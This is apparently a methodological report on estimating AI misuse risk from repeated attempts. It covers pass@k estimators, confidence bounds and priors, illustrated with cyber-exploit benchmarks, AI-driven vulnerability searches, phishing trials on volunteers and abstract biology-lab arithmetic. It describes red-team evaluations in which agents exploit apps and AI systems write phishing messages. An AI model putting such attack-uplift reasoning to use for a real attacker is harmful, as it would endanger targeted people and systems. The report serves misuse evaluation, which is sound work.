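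Benchmarks give little information about r. Lee and Brumley did not test whether an exploit would still work if the attacker were unsure of the software version or if the software's memory were in a different state. They warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

The ExploitGym results with defences on don't estimate r either, because the agents had a fresh run in which to adapt, whereas r concerns an exploit that the actor already has. Part of the fall from 157 to 45 is also probably due to chance. Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that the agents had solved, and an agent that has solved a task once won't solve it on every rerun. An evaluator could separate chance from the effect of the defences by rerunning the same tasks with the defences still off.

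These targets are also unmonitored, so an evaluator needs a separate estimate of the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign before applying such a result to a monitored system.

### Searching for unknown flaws

A benchmark supplies the security flaw to exploit, but an attacker may have to find one first. At that stage, reading the model's reports of possible flaws can cost more than generating them.

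In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan gives unusually full counts from 100 runs of o3, an OpenAI model, on about 3,300 lines of Linux code. The code contained a flaw he had already found by hand. The model reported the flaw in 8 runs, found nothing wrong in 66 and gave 28 false reports. (These add up to 102, so at least one count is slightly off.) Someone who didn't already know about the flaw would have had 36 reports to investigate, of which 8 were true.

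Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only 1 run of 100. The other reports, however, included a real flaw that he hadn't known about. He puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. If a specialist charged $100 an hour and took an hour to dismiss each false report, checking would cost about $5,000 for each real flaw, even if the model were free.

People sorting through a model's outputs can also miss successes. Some of o3's reports on the original flaw showed that Heelan's proposed fix was inadequate. He admits that he might not have read them closely enough to notice this among so many false reports.

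In that experiment o3 had no tools, so it couldn't test its own ideas. Agents that can run the software discard many false reports themselves. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe searches at Anthropic that used a tool for detecting memory errors as a program runs. All 112 flaws they had reported to Firefox's developers after testing an earlier model were real.

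Carlini and colleagues also report that about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, a figure they say "only makes sense with full hindsight". The search also produced several dozen other findings, so an actor who would accept any of them would have paid a few hundred dollars for each.

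In those 1,000 runs, each agent concentrated on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws, so the runs were not repeated attempts at one task. An evaluator can't use the pass@k formula to predict from one success in a thousand what 2,000 runs would find, because the second thousand would cover less promising files or go over the same ones again.

Even when an automatic check rules out imaginary flaws, someone has to decide which of the real ones matter. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an account of a programme to find flaws in widely used software, people assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Of these, 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) deserved the rating. Human sorting and repair became the bottleneck, and some volunteer maintainers of the software asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

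Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts that such a high share of the findings are real flaws. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Five months into the programme, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, while its public ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish how many findings were false, because about 2,100 more reports were still waiting for a confirmed fix, and a real flaw may take longer to repair than a mistaken report takes to withdraw. His evidence on severity is stronger. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 92% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers had given those ratings to 51%.

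Results also depend on how many flaws are left to find. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Only one was real, and its severity was low.

An attacker has to do only some of this defensive work. A maintainer has to answer every report and repair every real flaw, while an attacker can drop anything that doesn't soon lead to a working exploit and may need only one that does. The false findings in a defensive programme therefore overstate the work for an attacker who can test exploits automatically. They are a better guide to the work for an attacker who has to read reports by hand.

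An actor may also have a tool that helps sort real flaws from false ones. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a free search tool that runs the least demanding checks first. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it narrowed 15,232 functions to 49 before looking for flaws. It then checks for reasons its findings could be wrong and tries to reproduce the remaining ones in an isolated environment. Tests of a model alone, such as Heelan's, can't establish the false-positive rate of an actor who uses such a tool.

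### Biology and the wait for a result

In biology, a model can write a hundred laboratory plans in an hour, and an expert can read one without touching any equipment, but only laboratory work shows whether a plan works. The result of that work depends on the condition of the materials, the equipment and the skill of the person doing it, as well as the plan.

Delay alone can rule out a large k, for example when an actor has a year, p is 5%, and the actor must wait for the result of each attempt before starting the next.

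| Time per attempt | Attempts in a year | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 365 | practically 100% |
| One week | 52 | 93% |
| Six weeks | 8 | 34% |
| Three months | 4 | 19% |

A model that wrote plans ten times faster would hardly change the lower rows, but one that shortened the laboratory work enough to cut each attempt from three months to six weeks would raise the actor's chance from 19% to 34% with no improvement in p.

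Limited materials and the risk of exposure further reduce the number of attempts someone can make. An attempt may use up something that is hard to replace, and every purchase or request for help could make someone suspicious. Practice may raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by improving skill. But people can learn only from failures they understand, and it's often unclear after a failed experiment whether the plan was wrong or the person made a mistake.

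Being able to check the work partway through can help an actor as much as a better plan. If a procedure has five stages that each work 80% of the time, an actor who can check each stage before starting the next repeats only the stages that fail, and carries out 6.25 stages on average. An actor who can check only the finished product succeeds in 33% of complete rounds, and carries out about 15 stages on average. A system that helped someone interpret intermediate results could therefore save more than half the work, but an evaluation that graded only the original instructions would not detect this.

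*De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) is a benign example of combining design with laboratory testing. The researchers used an AI system to design proteins that should attach to a chosen target protein. They tested 95 designs against each of five targets, and about 19% attached.

That 19% is the share of designs that worked after the team had used another program to discard unpromising ones, so it is not the success rate of the system's raw output. The team also tested designs in batches. A laboratory that can test 95 designs side by side waits for results once, whereas a person who can test only one at a time waits 95 times. An evaluator therefore has to ask how many tests the actor can run at once as well as how long each one takes.

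Evaluators usually can't run the experiment for a harmful task safely or legally, so they ask experts to grade written answers. Grading can show whether a plan is complete, whether it contains mistakes a specialist would recognise and whether a model can explain an unexpected result, but not whether a novice would carry out the plan correctly. Trials in which novices perform a harmless task in a laboratory give better evidence of that, but they cost far more.

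An evaluator can test how well expert grades predict success by using a harmless procedure of similar difficulty. Suppose a model writes twenty plans, experts grade them all, and a laboratory then carries out all twenty. Four of the plans work. The experts had passed three of those four, but also nine of the sixteen that failed. A plan with a passing grade therefore works 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a plan chosen at random, so the grade is almost useless as a predictor. Twenty plans are too few to measure the error rates precisely, but enough to warn the evaluator when grades are this poor.

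An evaluator who reports only the best of a hundred graded plans assumes that the actor has an expert who can pick it out. For a novice working alone, the evaluator should grade a plan chosen at random or the one the model recommends. The difference between that grade and the best plan's grade shows how much the expert's choice contributed.

### Deception and the number of victims

In fraud and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links), the actor can tell whether an attempt worked by whether the target replies, enters a password or sends money. This check takes almost no effort. Each new person is a fresh attempt, but somebody who has seen through one message will probably be harder to fool with the next.

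Pass@k gives an evaluator very little information about a mass campaign. If an actor writes to 2,000 people, at least one success is practically certain whether the success rate per person, p, is 1% or 5%, but the expected number of victims rises from 20 to 100. Because the harm grows with the number of victims, the evaluator should report the expected number of successes, which is the number of people multiplied by p.

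The expected number of successes also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on whether attempts are independent. Suppose an actor writes to 50 employees of one firm, with an average success rate of 5%. The expected number of successes is 2.5, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. Now suppose the firm's mail filter blocks the whole batch half the time, and each message has a 10% chance of success when the batch gets through. The expected number is still 2.5, but the chance of at least one success falls to 50%.

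If the actor needs only one employee's password to enter a network, the chance of at least one success is still the right measure. The evaluator then has to account for obstacles that all the attempts share, such as the filter, and for the possibility that one suspicious employee warns the others.

Trials on people give some idea of p. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent messages to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked on a link. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for personalised messages by human experts, 54% for messages that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for messages that the system wrote with some human help.

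With about 25 people in each group, these rates could be off by up to 20 percentage points either way. The trial is good evidence that the AI system's messages worked better than ordinary spam, but it is too small to show that the system was as good as an expert. If the rates are right, a thousand messages would bring 540 clicks instead of 120, or 4.5 times as many, while pass@k for ten recipients would rise only from 72% to almost 100%. The AI system got no more clicks than the experts did, so its uplift for an actor who could already write such messages would be the time and money it saved.

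In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) later tested AI-written messages on 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. This rate was lower than in the earlier trial, so an evaluator can't take p from one trial and apply it to a different group. Because both the people and the messages differed between the trials, the lower rate doesn't show that AI systems had become worse at deception or that older people are harder to fool.

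A click also doesn't mean that the target has lost anything. Some people who click will leave the page without entering anything, and security software sometimes opens links automatically. In a longer fraud, a target may reply for weeks and never pay. Those replies are false positives for the actor, who spends time on each of them. An AI system that could carry on the conversations for the actor would reduce that time, even if it persuaded nobody new. An evaluation that stopped at the first click or reply would not measure this saving, just as a cyber evaluation that stops at a crash does not measure the work of building an exploit.

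### The domains side by side

The values of k here are rough judgements about an actor without a state's resources, and an evaluator should replace them with figures for the actor in question.

| | Cyber, on a copy | Cyber, live target | Biology | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The actor's own software | The actor, from the target's behaviour | Whoever does the laboratory work | The person targeted |
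| Cost of a check | Near zero if a program can run the exploit; skilled reading if not | Little money, but possible exposure | Materials, equipment and skilled labour | Near zero |
| Delay | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to days | Days to months | Minutes to weeks |
| False positives | Rare for tested exploits, common for untested reports | Usually rare | Common among written plans | Clicks and replies that lead to nothing |
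| Effect of a failure | None | May alert defenders or close the route | Uses time and materials, and may attract attention | Loses one person and may warn others |
| Plausible k | Hundreds or thousands | One to a few per target | A few a year, or more with tests in batches | One or two per person, across thousands of people |
| Suitable measure | Pass@k and cost per success | Success within the first few attempts | Pass@k for the number of laboratory tests available | Expected number of successes and cost per success |

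## Running repeated attempts and estimating pass@k

If an evaluator decides that an actor could make ten attempts at a task, it is better to run the task more times than that, perhaps 20 or 50, and use the results to estimate how often ten attempts would include at least one success. Making only ten runs and noting whether any succeeded gives a single yes or no per task, which depends heavily on luck. The estimate assumes that every run at a task has the same chance of success and that no run affects another, so the evaluator has to set up the runs to make this true.

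### Setting up the runs

*MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find and exploit flaws in 13 Android apps. Each agent had two hours per run and could submit one exploit. A program then replayed the exploit on a fresh copy of the app and checked whether it broke any of the app's security rules. An evaluator should set limits like those on time and submissions before the first run and keep them the same throughout.

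Every run also needs a clean environment. An agent that changes a setting on a test server may make the next run easier, or impossible if it crashes the server. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built Thinkingbox, a test system for office tasks such as refunds and insurance claims. It restores the original records and opens a separate session for the agent's tools before each attempt, because pass@k becomes unreliable if attempts share records or leftover changes. For the same reason, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, restore a saved copy of the whole machine before each trial of an exploit.

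The evaluator should vary whatever a real actor would vary, such as the wording of the request. Suppose an actor could think of five wordings, one of which works half the time and four of which never work. An actor who picks a wording at random for each attempt has a p of 10% and a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. An actor who picks one wording at random and keeps using it has only a 20% chance. An evaluator who tested a single wording would find a p of either 50% or zero, and neither would describe the first actor. Drawing a wording at random for every run solves this problem because every run then has the first actor's p of 10%.

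The agent program, which is the software that connects the model to its tools, also affects the success rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. One of them, Devstral-2, fixed 63.5% with one agent program and 34.9% with another. An actor would presumably try both and keep the better one.

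Setting the temperature to zero, as some evaluators do, doesn't guarantee identical runs, because small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic can still change a token. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs at temperature zero in which the model's first 93 tokens were the same. The model then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. The first run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded. A temperature of zero can also understate how capable a model would be for an actor. DeepSWE-preview, another of the three models, fixed 20.4% of the faults at temperature zero and 31.4% at its recommended setting.

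The evaluator should keep a record of every run, including the ones that went wrong. In 48 of the 500 runs in MobileCyBench, the agent produced no exploit that the software could score, usually because it had stopped early. Zhang and colleagues counted these as failures. Dropping them would have raised the success rate from 24.8% to 27.4%. The two Claude models refused to continue in 66 runs, but 11 of those runs still succeeded, in some cases because the agent had saved a working exploit before it refused. An evaluator who marked every refusal as a failure would have missed these successes.

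The records can also show changes in the set-up. The agent program for Claude Opus 4.8 was updated partway through, and the success rate was 30% in the 30 runs with the old version and 20% in the 70 runs with the new one. Chance could easily explain a gap of that size, but the comparison was possible only because the records included version numbers.

### Attempts that build on earlier failures

Pass@k doesn't describe a person who reads the error message after each failure and changes the request, or an agent that tries again with its failed attempt still in view. In such a sequence, p changes from one attempt to the next. Let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds after one failure, and so on. The probability of at least one success is then

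success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

If p, the chance of success per attempt, starts at 2% and the actor learns enough from each failure to raise it by one percentage point, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 49%, compared with 18% if p stays at 2%.

To measure this, the evaluator has to run whole sequences of attempts and reset the environment only between sequences. If 18 of 40 sequences include a success by the tenth attempt, the estimate for ten attempts is 45%. Pooling the attempts from all 40 sequences and putting the overall success rate into the pass@k formula would be a mistake, because later attempts depend on earlier ones.

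Each sequence counts as a single observation however many attempts it contains, so collecting enough observations takes many attempts. This is harder with human participants because their memories can't be reset, so each participant can provide only one sequence per task. Learning within a run doesn't cause this problem. An agent may test an exploit fifty times and improve it each time, and the whole run is still one draw.

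### Estimating pass@k from n runs

Suppose the evaluator makes n independent runs at a task and c of them succeed. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to put the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula in place of p. This is the plug-in estimate:

plug-in estimate = 1 − (1 − c/n)^k

With one success in 20 runs, it gives 40% for ten attempts.

Chen and colleagues used a different estimate for Codex. Imagine writing the result of each run on a card, shuffling the n cards and dealing a hand of k. The number of possible hands is C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k things from n. A hand without a success has to come entirely from the n − c failures, so there are C(n − c, k) of those. The estimate is the share of hands that contain at least one success:

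unbiased estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With one success among 20 cards, half of all ten-card hands include it, so the estimate is 50%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true pass@k. Any k of the n runs, chosen without looking at their results, are independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This holds for every possible group of k runs, so the share of groups without a success also averages (1 − p)^k. Overlap between the groups doesn't change this average, but it makes the estimate less precise than it would be with separate runs for each group.

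The plug-in estimate is equivalent to putting each card back before drawing the next. Some cards then come up more than once, so ten draws from 20 cards turn up only about eight different cards on average. That is why the plug-in estimate is too low on average, as Chen and colleagues found.

Suppose p is really 5%, so that the true pass@10 is 40%. An evaluator who makes 20 runs will get one of these results.

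| Successes in 20 runs | Probability of this result | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 65% | 76% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 80% | 89% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 89% or more | 96% or more |
| Average | | 34% | 40% |

The unbiased estimate is correct on average, but no single evaluation can give the true value. More than a third of evaluations give an estimate of 0%, and the rest give at least 50%. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 32 percentage points, and making 200 runs instead of 20 would reduce it to about 10. An estimate of 0% doesn't show that p is zero, and results with no successes or only one need their own intervals.

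On a single task, the plug-in estimate is slightly closer to the truth, with a typical error of 29 points. The unbiased estimate is better when the evaluator averages over many tasks, because averaging cancels most of the random error but not the bias. Over a hundred tasks like this one, the unbiased estimate would typically be off by about 3 points and the plug-in estimate by about 7, nearly all of it from bias. The bias also shrinks as n grows, so an evaluator using the plug-in estimate could raise a model's score just by making more runs.

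*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making between 2k and 4k runs per task. On the 974 short programming tasks of MBPP, it calculates a worst-case margin of error of 1.4 or 2.0 percentage points, depending on the setting. These margins are small mostly because MBPP has so many tasks. With the same number of runs per task on only ten tasks, they would be about 14 and 20 points. A misuse evaluation may well have only ten tasks, so evaluators should calculate the margin for their own test instead of relying on a rule from a much larger one.

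The unbiased estimate also requires k to be no larger than n, since nobody can deal a hand of 30 from 20 cards.

### Averaging over tasks

With several tasks, the evaluator should estimate pass@k for each task and then average the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that averaging the per-attempt success rates first gives a different quantity. If a model has a success rate of 20% on half the tasks and can't do the rest, its average rate of 10% would give a pass@20 of 88% instead of the true 49%.

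Averaging p across tasks before computing pass@k overestimates the average pass@k unless p is the same for every task or k is 1. This happens because extra attempts bring diminishing returns. Raising p from 10% to 20% on one task increases pass@20 by much less than lowering p from 10% to zero on another reduces it.

Differences between tasks can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose Model A has a 40% chance of success per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, while Model B has a 5% chance per attempt on all of them.

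| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 46% | 23% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 64% |
| 100 | 50% | 99% |

Model B overtakes Model A at the 14th attempt, so which model is more dangerous depends on how many attempts an actor gets. An actor with three attempts would do better with Model A, if Model A can do the task at all, while an actor with a hundred would do better with Model B.

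Training can produce the same pattern in real models. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version trained further on office tasks like those in Thinkingbox. The trained version had a higher pass@1 in all five areas of work, by 4 to 14.5 points. At five attempts the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 attempts the two versions were almost level. The training had mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do.

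*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) followed a model through training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with 320 samples for each of 150 problems. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@64 levelled off and then declined, and the range of solutions the model found shrank by about two thirds. An evaluator who looked only at pass@1 would have concluded that the later model was more capable, even though it was slightly less likely to give an actor with 64 attempts at least one correct solution.

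### Two attempts at MobileCyBench

MobileCyBench shows how inaccurate the assumption of a common p can be. Zhang and colleagues tested five agents on each app in two attacker roles, a malicious app on the victim's phone and a remote attacker, with and without the app's source code. This gave 250 configurations, excluding remote attacks on one app that has no server. They ran each configuration twice and counted it as a success if either run succeeded.

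Of the 500 runs, 124 (24.8%) succeeded. If every configuration had a 24.8% chance of success per run, about 15 of the 250 would have succeeded twice and about 109 at least once.

| Result of the two runs | Expected with a common p | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 15.4 | 47 |
| One success | 93.2 | 30 |
| No successes | 141.4 | 173 |
| At least one success | 108.6 (43%) | 77 (31%) |

The second run succeeded in 47 of the 63 configurations where the first had succeeded (75%), but in only 14 of the 187 where the first had failed (7%). A failed first run was therefore strong evidence that the second would also fail.

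Some apps were much less predictable than others. For wallabag, an app for saving articles, 20 configurations succeeded at least once and 19 of them succeeded twice. For Nextcloud Talk, a chat app, eight succeeded at least once and only one succeeded twice. A single run per configuration would have found nearly all of the successful configurations for wallabag but only about half of those for Nextcloud Talk.

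A second success with the same configuration usually involved the same flaw as the first. Of the 47 configurations that succeeded twice, Zhang and colleagues could identify the flaw in both runs for 44, and it was the same flaw in 42 of those. This doesn't matter to an actor who needs only one way in, but an actor who wants several would have to change the instructions instead of just running the agent again.

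Two runs per configuration aren't enough to estimate pass@100. Suppose that 33% of the configurations have a 76% chance of success on each attempt and the rest never succeed. The expected result is 47 configurations with two successes and 30 with one, exactly as observed. Now suppose that 18% of the configurations always succeed and the rest have an 8% chance on each attempt. The expected result is the same, but pass@100 would be 33% in the first case and practically 100% in the second.

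Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, apart from exceptional cases, n runs per task determine average pass@k only up to k = n, even with an unlimited number of tasks. To estimate it for larger k, an evaluator has to make more runs per task or assume something about how the chance of success per run varies between tasks.

### Uncertainty over runs and uncertainty over tasks

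A score can be off because the runs happened to go well or badly, or because the evaluator happened to choose easy or hard tasks. More runs reduce only the error from the runs. Milletarì and Kundu give the formula for pass@1, averaged over M tasks with n runs each:

variance of the average = (variance of p between tasks) / M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nM)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero and the first does not change.

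In one simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, a task's probability of success could be anything from 0 to 100%. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

Which standard error to report depends on what the score is meant to describe. If the evaluator cares only about those 20 tasks, the right one includes only the error from the runs, which was 2.0 points in the simulation. This would suit a test of a few specific steps that experts consider critical to a harmful project. If the tasks represent a wider set, such as all the apps an attacker might target, the larger standard error is the right one.

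The same choice affects how to divide a fixed number of runs among tasks. Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 runs and p varies as widely as in the simulation. Running each of 20 tasks 50 times would give a standard error of 6.6 points for average pass@1 over the wider set, while running each of 200 tasks 5 times would give 2.4 points. But with 5 runs per task, the evaluator could estimate pass@k only up to k = 5. If the actor has 50 attempts, the evaluator has to use fewer tasks or pay for more runs.

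In MobileCyBench, the agents succeeded at least once in 31% of 250 configurations. Treating these as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 37%. However, the configurations involve only 13 apps, and an app with an obvious flaw is easy for every agent. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeatedly resampled the 13 apps with replacement, recalculating the rate each time, and got an interval of 17% to 47%. Three flaws in two of the apps accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs, so a different choice of apps could easily have produced a very different score.

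Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, because an easy app helps both. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded at least once in 19 of its 50 configurations and GLM-5.2, an open model, in 10. The intervals for these two rates overlap, but GPT-5.6-Sol alone succeeded in nine configurations and GLM-5.2 alone in none. If the agents were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 250 times. Of the ten pairwise comparisons between the five agents, only this one remained statistically significant after Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

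### How much agent scores vary

Researchers published several studies of run-to-run variation in 2026. In the largest, Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times each on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst passes through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At the typical level of variation, an evaluator would need about nine passes per agent to detect a real difference of 2 points and 36 to detect one of 1 point.

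Scores on smaller tests can vary much more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete reruns of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks succeeded or failed independently within each rerun, the standard deviation could be at most 4.7 points. The excess may be chance, or something may have shifted the results of many tasks in the same direction. The AI judge could have done this, because it wrote new grading criteria for every rerun.

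Some tests are more stable. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports three complete reruns for each of two models, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 points and no change in the models' ranking. In a separate test, the AI judge scored the same finished runs three times, and its scores alone varied by almost as much. An evaluator who uses an AI judge should repeat this test, because variation in the judge's scores doesn't reflect a change in an actor's chance of success. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), two evaluations of one model differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks.

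A model's average score can stay stable across repeated runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one model on 32 coding scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 on a 100-point scale, but the model passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. On one expense-claims task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

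Differences between models can be partly due to chance. In *Business Arena* (2026), where agents run simulated companies, 35% of the variation in final wealth was between runs of the same model.

Most of these figures are averages over many tasks, and a small change in an average may not matter to a misuse evaluator. But if p on a single dangerous task rises from zero to 1%, pass@100 rises from zero to 63%, which can matter a great deal. Ten runs of that task, the number Bjarnason and colleagues made, would still show no successes about 90% of the time.

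## Interpreting few or no successes

When every run of a dangerous task fails, the estimated success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The failures only rule out rates so high that at least one success would almost certainly have occurred. An evaluator should therefore report the highest success rate per attempt, p, that is still plausible given the failures.

If each run succeeds with probability p, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

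upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate p is the value at which the probability of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, equals 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests.

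| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on p | Rule of three | Pass@10 at the bound | Pass@100 at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 95% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% |

When all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on p, the success rate per attempt, is the value at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. If p were that high, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A hundred failed runs are therefore weak evidence that an actor who can make a hundred attempts would fail. They are compatible with a p of about 3%, which would give that actor about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

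Ruling out a high pass@k takes many more than k runs. If all n runs fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). For this bound to be 5% or lower, n must be at least k × ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58 times k. That means about 584 failed runs for an actor with ten attempts and 5,840 for one with a hundred.

### What the bound depends on

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound over repeated tests, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out for the same formula. It isn't the probability that p is below this particular bound. The formula also requires independent runs, so a shared fault would make it invalid. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a broken tool makes every run fail. If p is otherwise 3%, a hundred runs would all fail 14% of the time instead of 5%, and extra runs could not bring this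 below 10%. A better precaution than adding runs is to put a known solution through the same set-up and confirm that the check accepts it.

The bound also applies only to the agent program, instructions and limits that the evaluator used, and an actor may have better ones. Kaur uses a made-up example to show why better instructions can provide more evidence than extra runs. A red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. A fixed set of prompts that draws harmful output 0.1% of the time from a dangerous model and 0.05% from a safe one would need about 4,400 failures to provide the same evidence.

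How much a result should change someone's mind depends on which rates they are comparing. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, getting no harmful outputs is about 14 times more likely at the lower rate. Getting exactly one is still about seven times more likely at the lower rate, because a 1% rate would usually produce around five. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, getting no harmful outputs is only 1.3 times more likely at the lower rate, which is very weak evidence.

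### One success

A single success shows that the task is possible, provided the check was correct. A check that passes one failure in a thousand would produce about one false success in a thousand runs of an impossible task, so the evaluator should examine a lone success by hand. Even a real success leaves the success probability p very uncertain.

The usual shortcut, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, breaks down here. For one success in 24 runs, it gives a range from −4% to 12%. An exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, avoids this by keeping every p at which the result would not be too surprising. For one success in n runs, the ends of the 95% interval solve these equations:

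lower end: 1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.025

upper end: (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.025

If the true success rate were at the lower end of the interval, one or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the same is true of one or no successes at the upper end. The interval is slightly wider than necessary because the number of successes is always a whole number. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains this in a proof for the lower limit.

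The success rates that Irregular gave for its two challenges, 1.7% and 4.16%, fit one success in 59 runs and one in 24. This is an inference from the percentages, and two successes in 118 and 48 runs would fit equally well. If there was only one success on each challenge, the intervals are very wide:

| Challenge | Inferred result | 95% interval for p | Reported cost per success | 95% interval for cost per success |
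|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic scheme | 1 in 59 | 0.04% to 9.1% | $224 | $42 to $8,900 |
| Network and 1-day | 1 in 24 | 0.11% to 21% | $965 | $190 to $38,000 |

These cost intervals treat Irregular's average cost per run as exact, so they are, if anything, too narrow. They overlap too much to tell which challenge is cheaper to solve. Irregular's view that both are practically solved is reasonable at the reported costs, but $38,000 would be too expensive for many actors who could pay $965. Two successes in 48 runs would narrow the network challenge's interval to about $280 to $7,900, so a cost per success should be reported with the number of runs.

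An evaluator can also put a lower bound on the cost per success when there are no successes, as Irregular mentions in a footnote. Since p is at most about 3/n, the cost per success is at least about a third of the total spent on runs. After spending $10,000 on failed runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average, but after spending $2, the lower bound is only about 67 cents.

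### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that p lies in a particular range, but it needs a prior, which states how likely each value of p was before the runs. The evaluator multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the observed results at that value, then rescales the products so they add up to 100%. When there are few or no successes, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

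Here are the results for three priors after a hundred failed runs. A uniform prior treats every p from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight near 0 and 100%. The third prior gives a 50% chance that the model can't do the task at all and spreads the rest evenly.

| Prior | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts |
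|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.9% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 1.9% | 29% |
| 50% on "impossible", the rest uniform | 0% | 0.5% |

The values in the last column vary by a factor of a hundred, although the evidence is the same. With the third prior, the failures raise the probability that the task is impossible from 50% to 99%. This may be reasonable if the evaluator has good grounds for the 50%, but a developer who wanted a reassuring result could get one by choosing this prior. Evaluators should fix the prior before the runs and show the result for at least one other prior.

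A prior can also narrow the interval after one success. With one success in 24 runs, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval for the cost per success of about $200 to $4,100, compared with $190 to $38,000 for the exact interval. The upper end is much lower because a uniform prior assigns only a 1% probability to p being below 1%.

Even 10,000 runs per task don't entirely remove the problem. Singh and Singh analysed public results with that many runs per task for Llama-3-70B on 140 programming-contest problems. The model never solved 87 of them. Counting those as impossible gives an average pass@1000 of 28.7%, while smoothing all the success rates with the Jeffreys prior gives 32.2%.

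### Stopping at the first success

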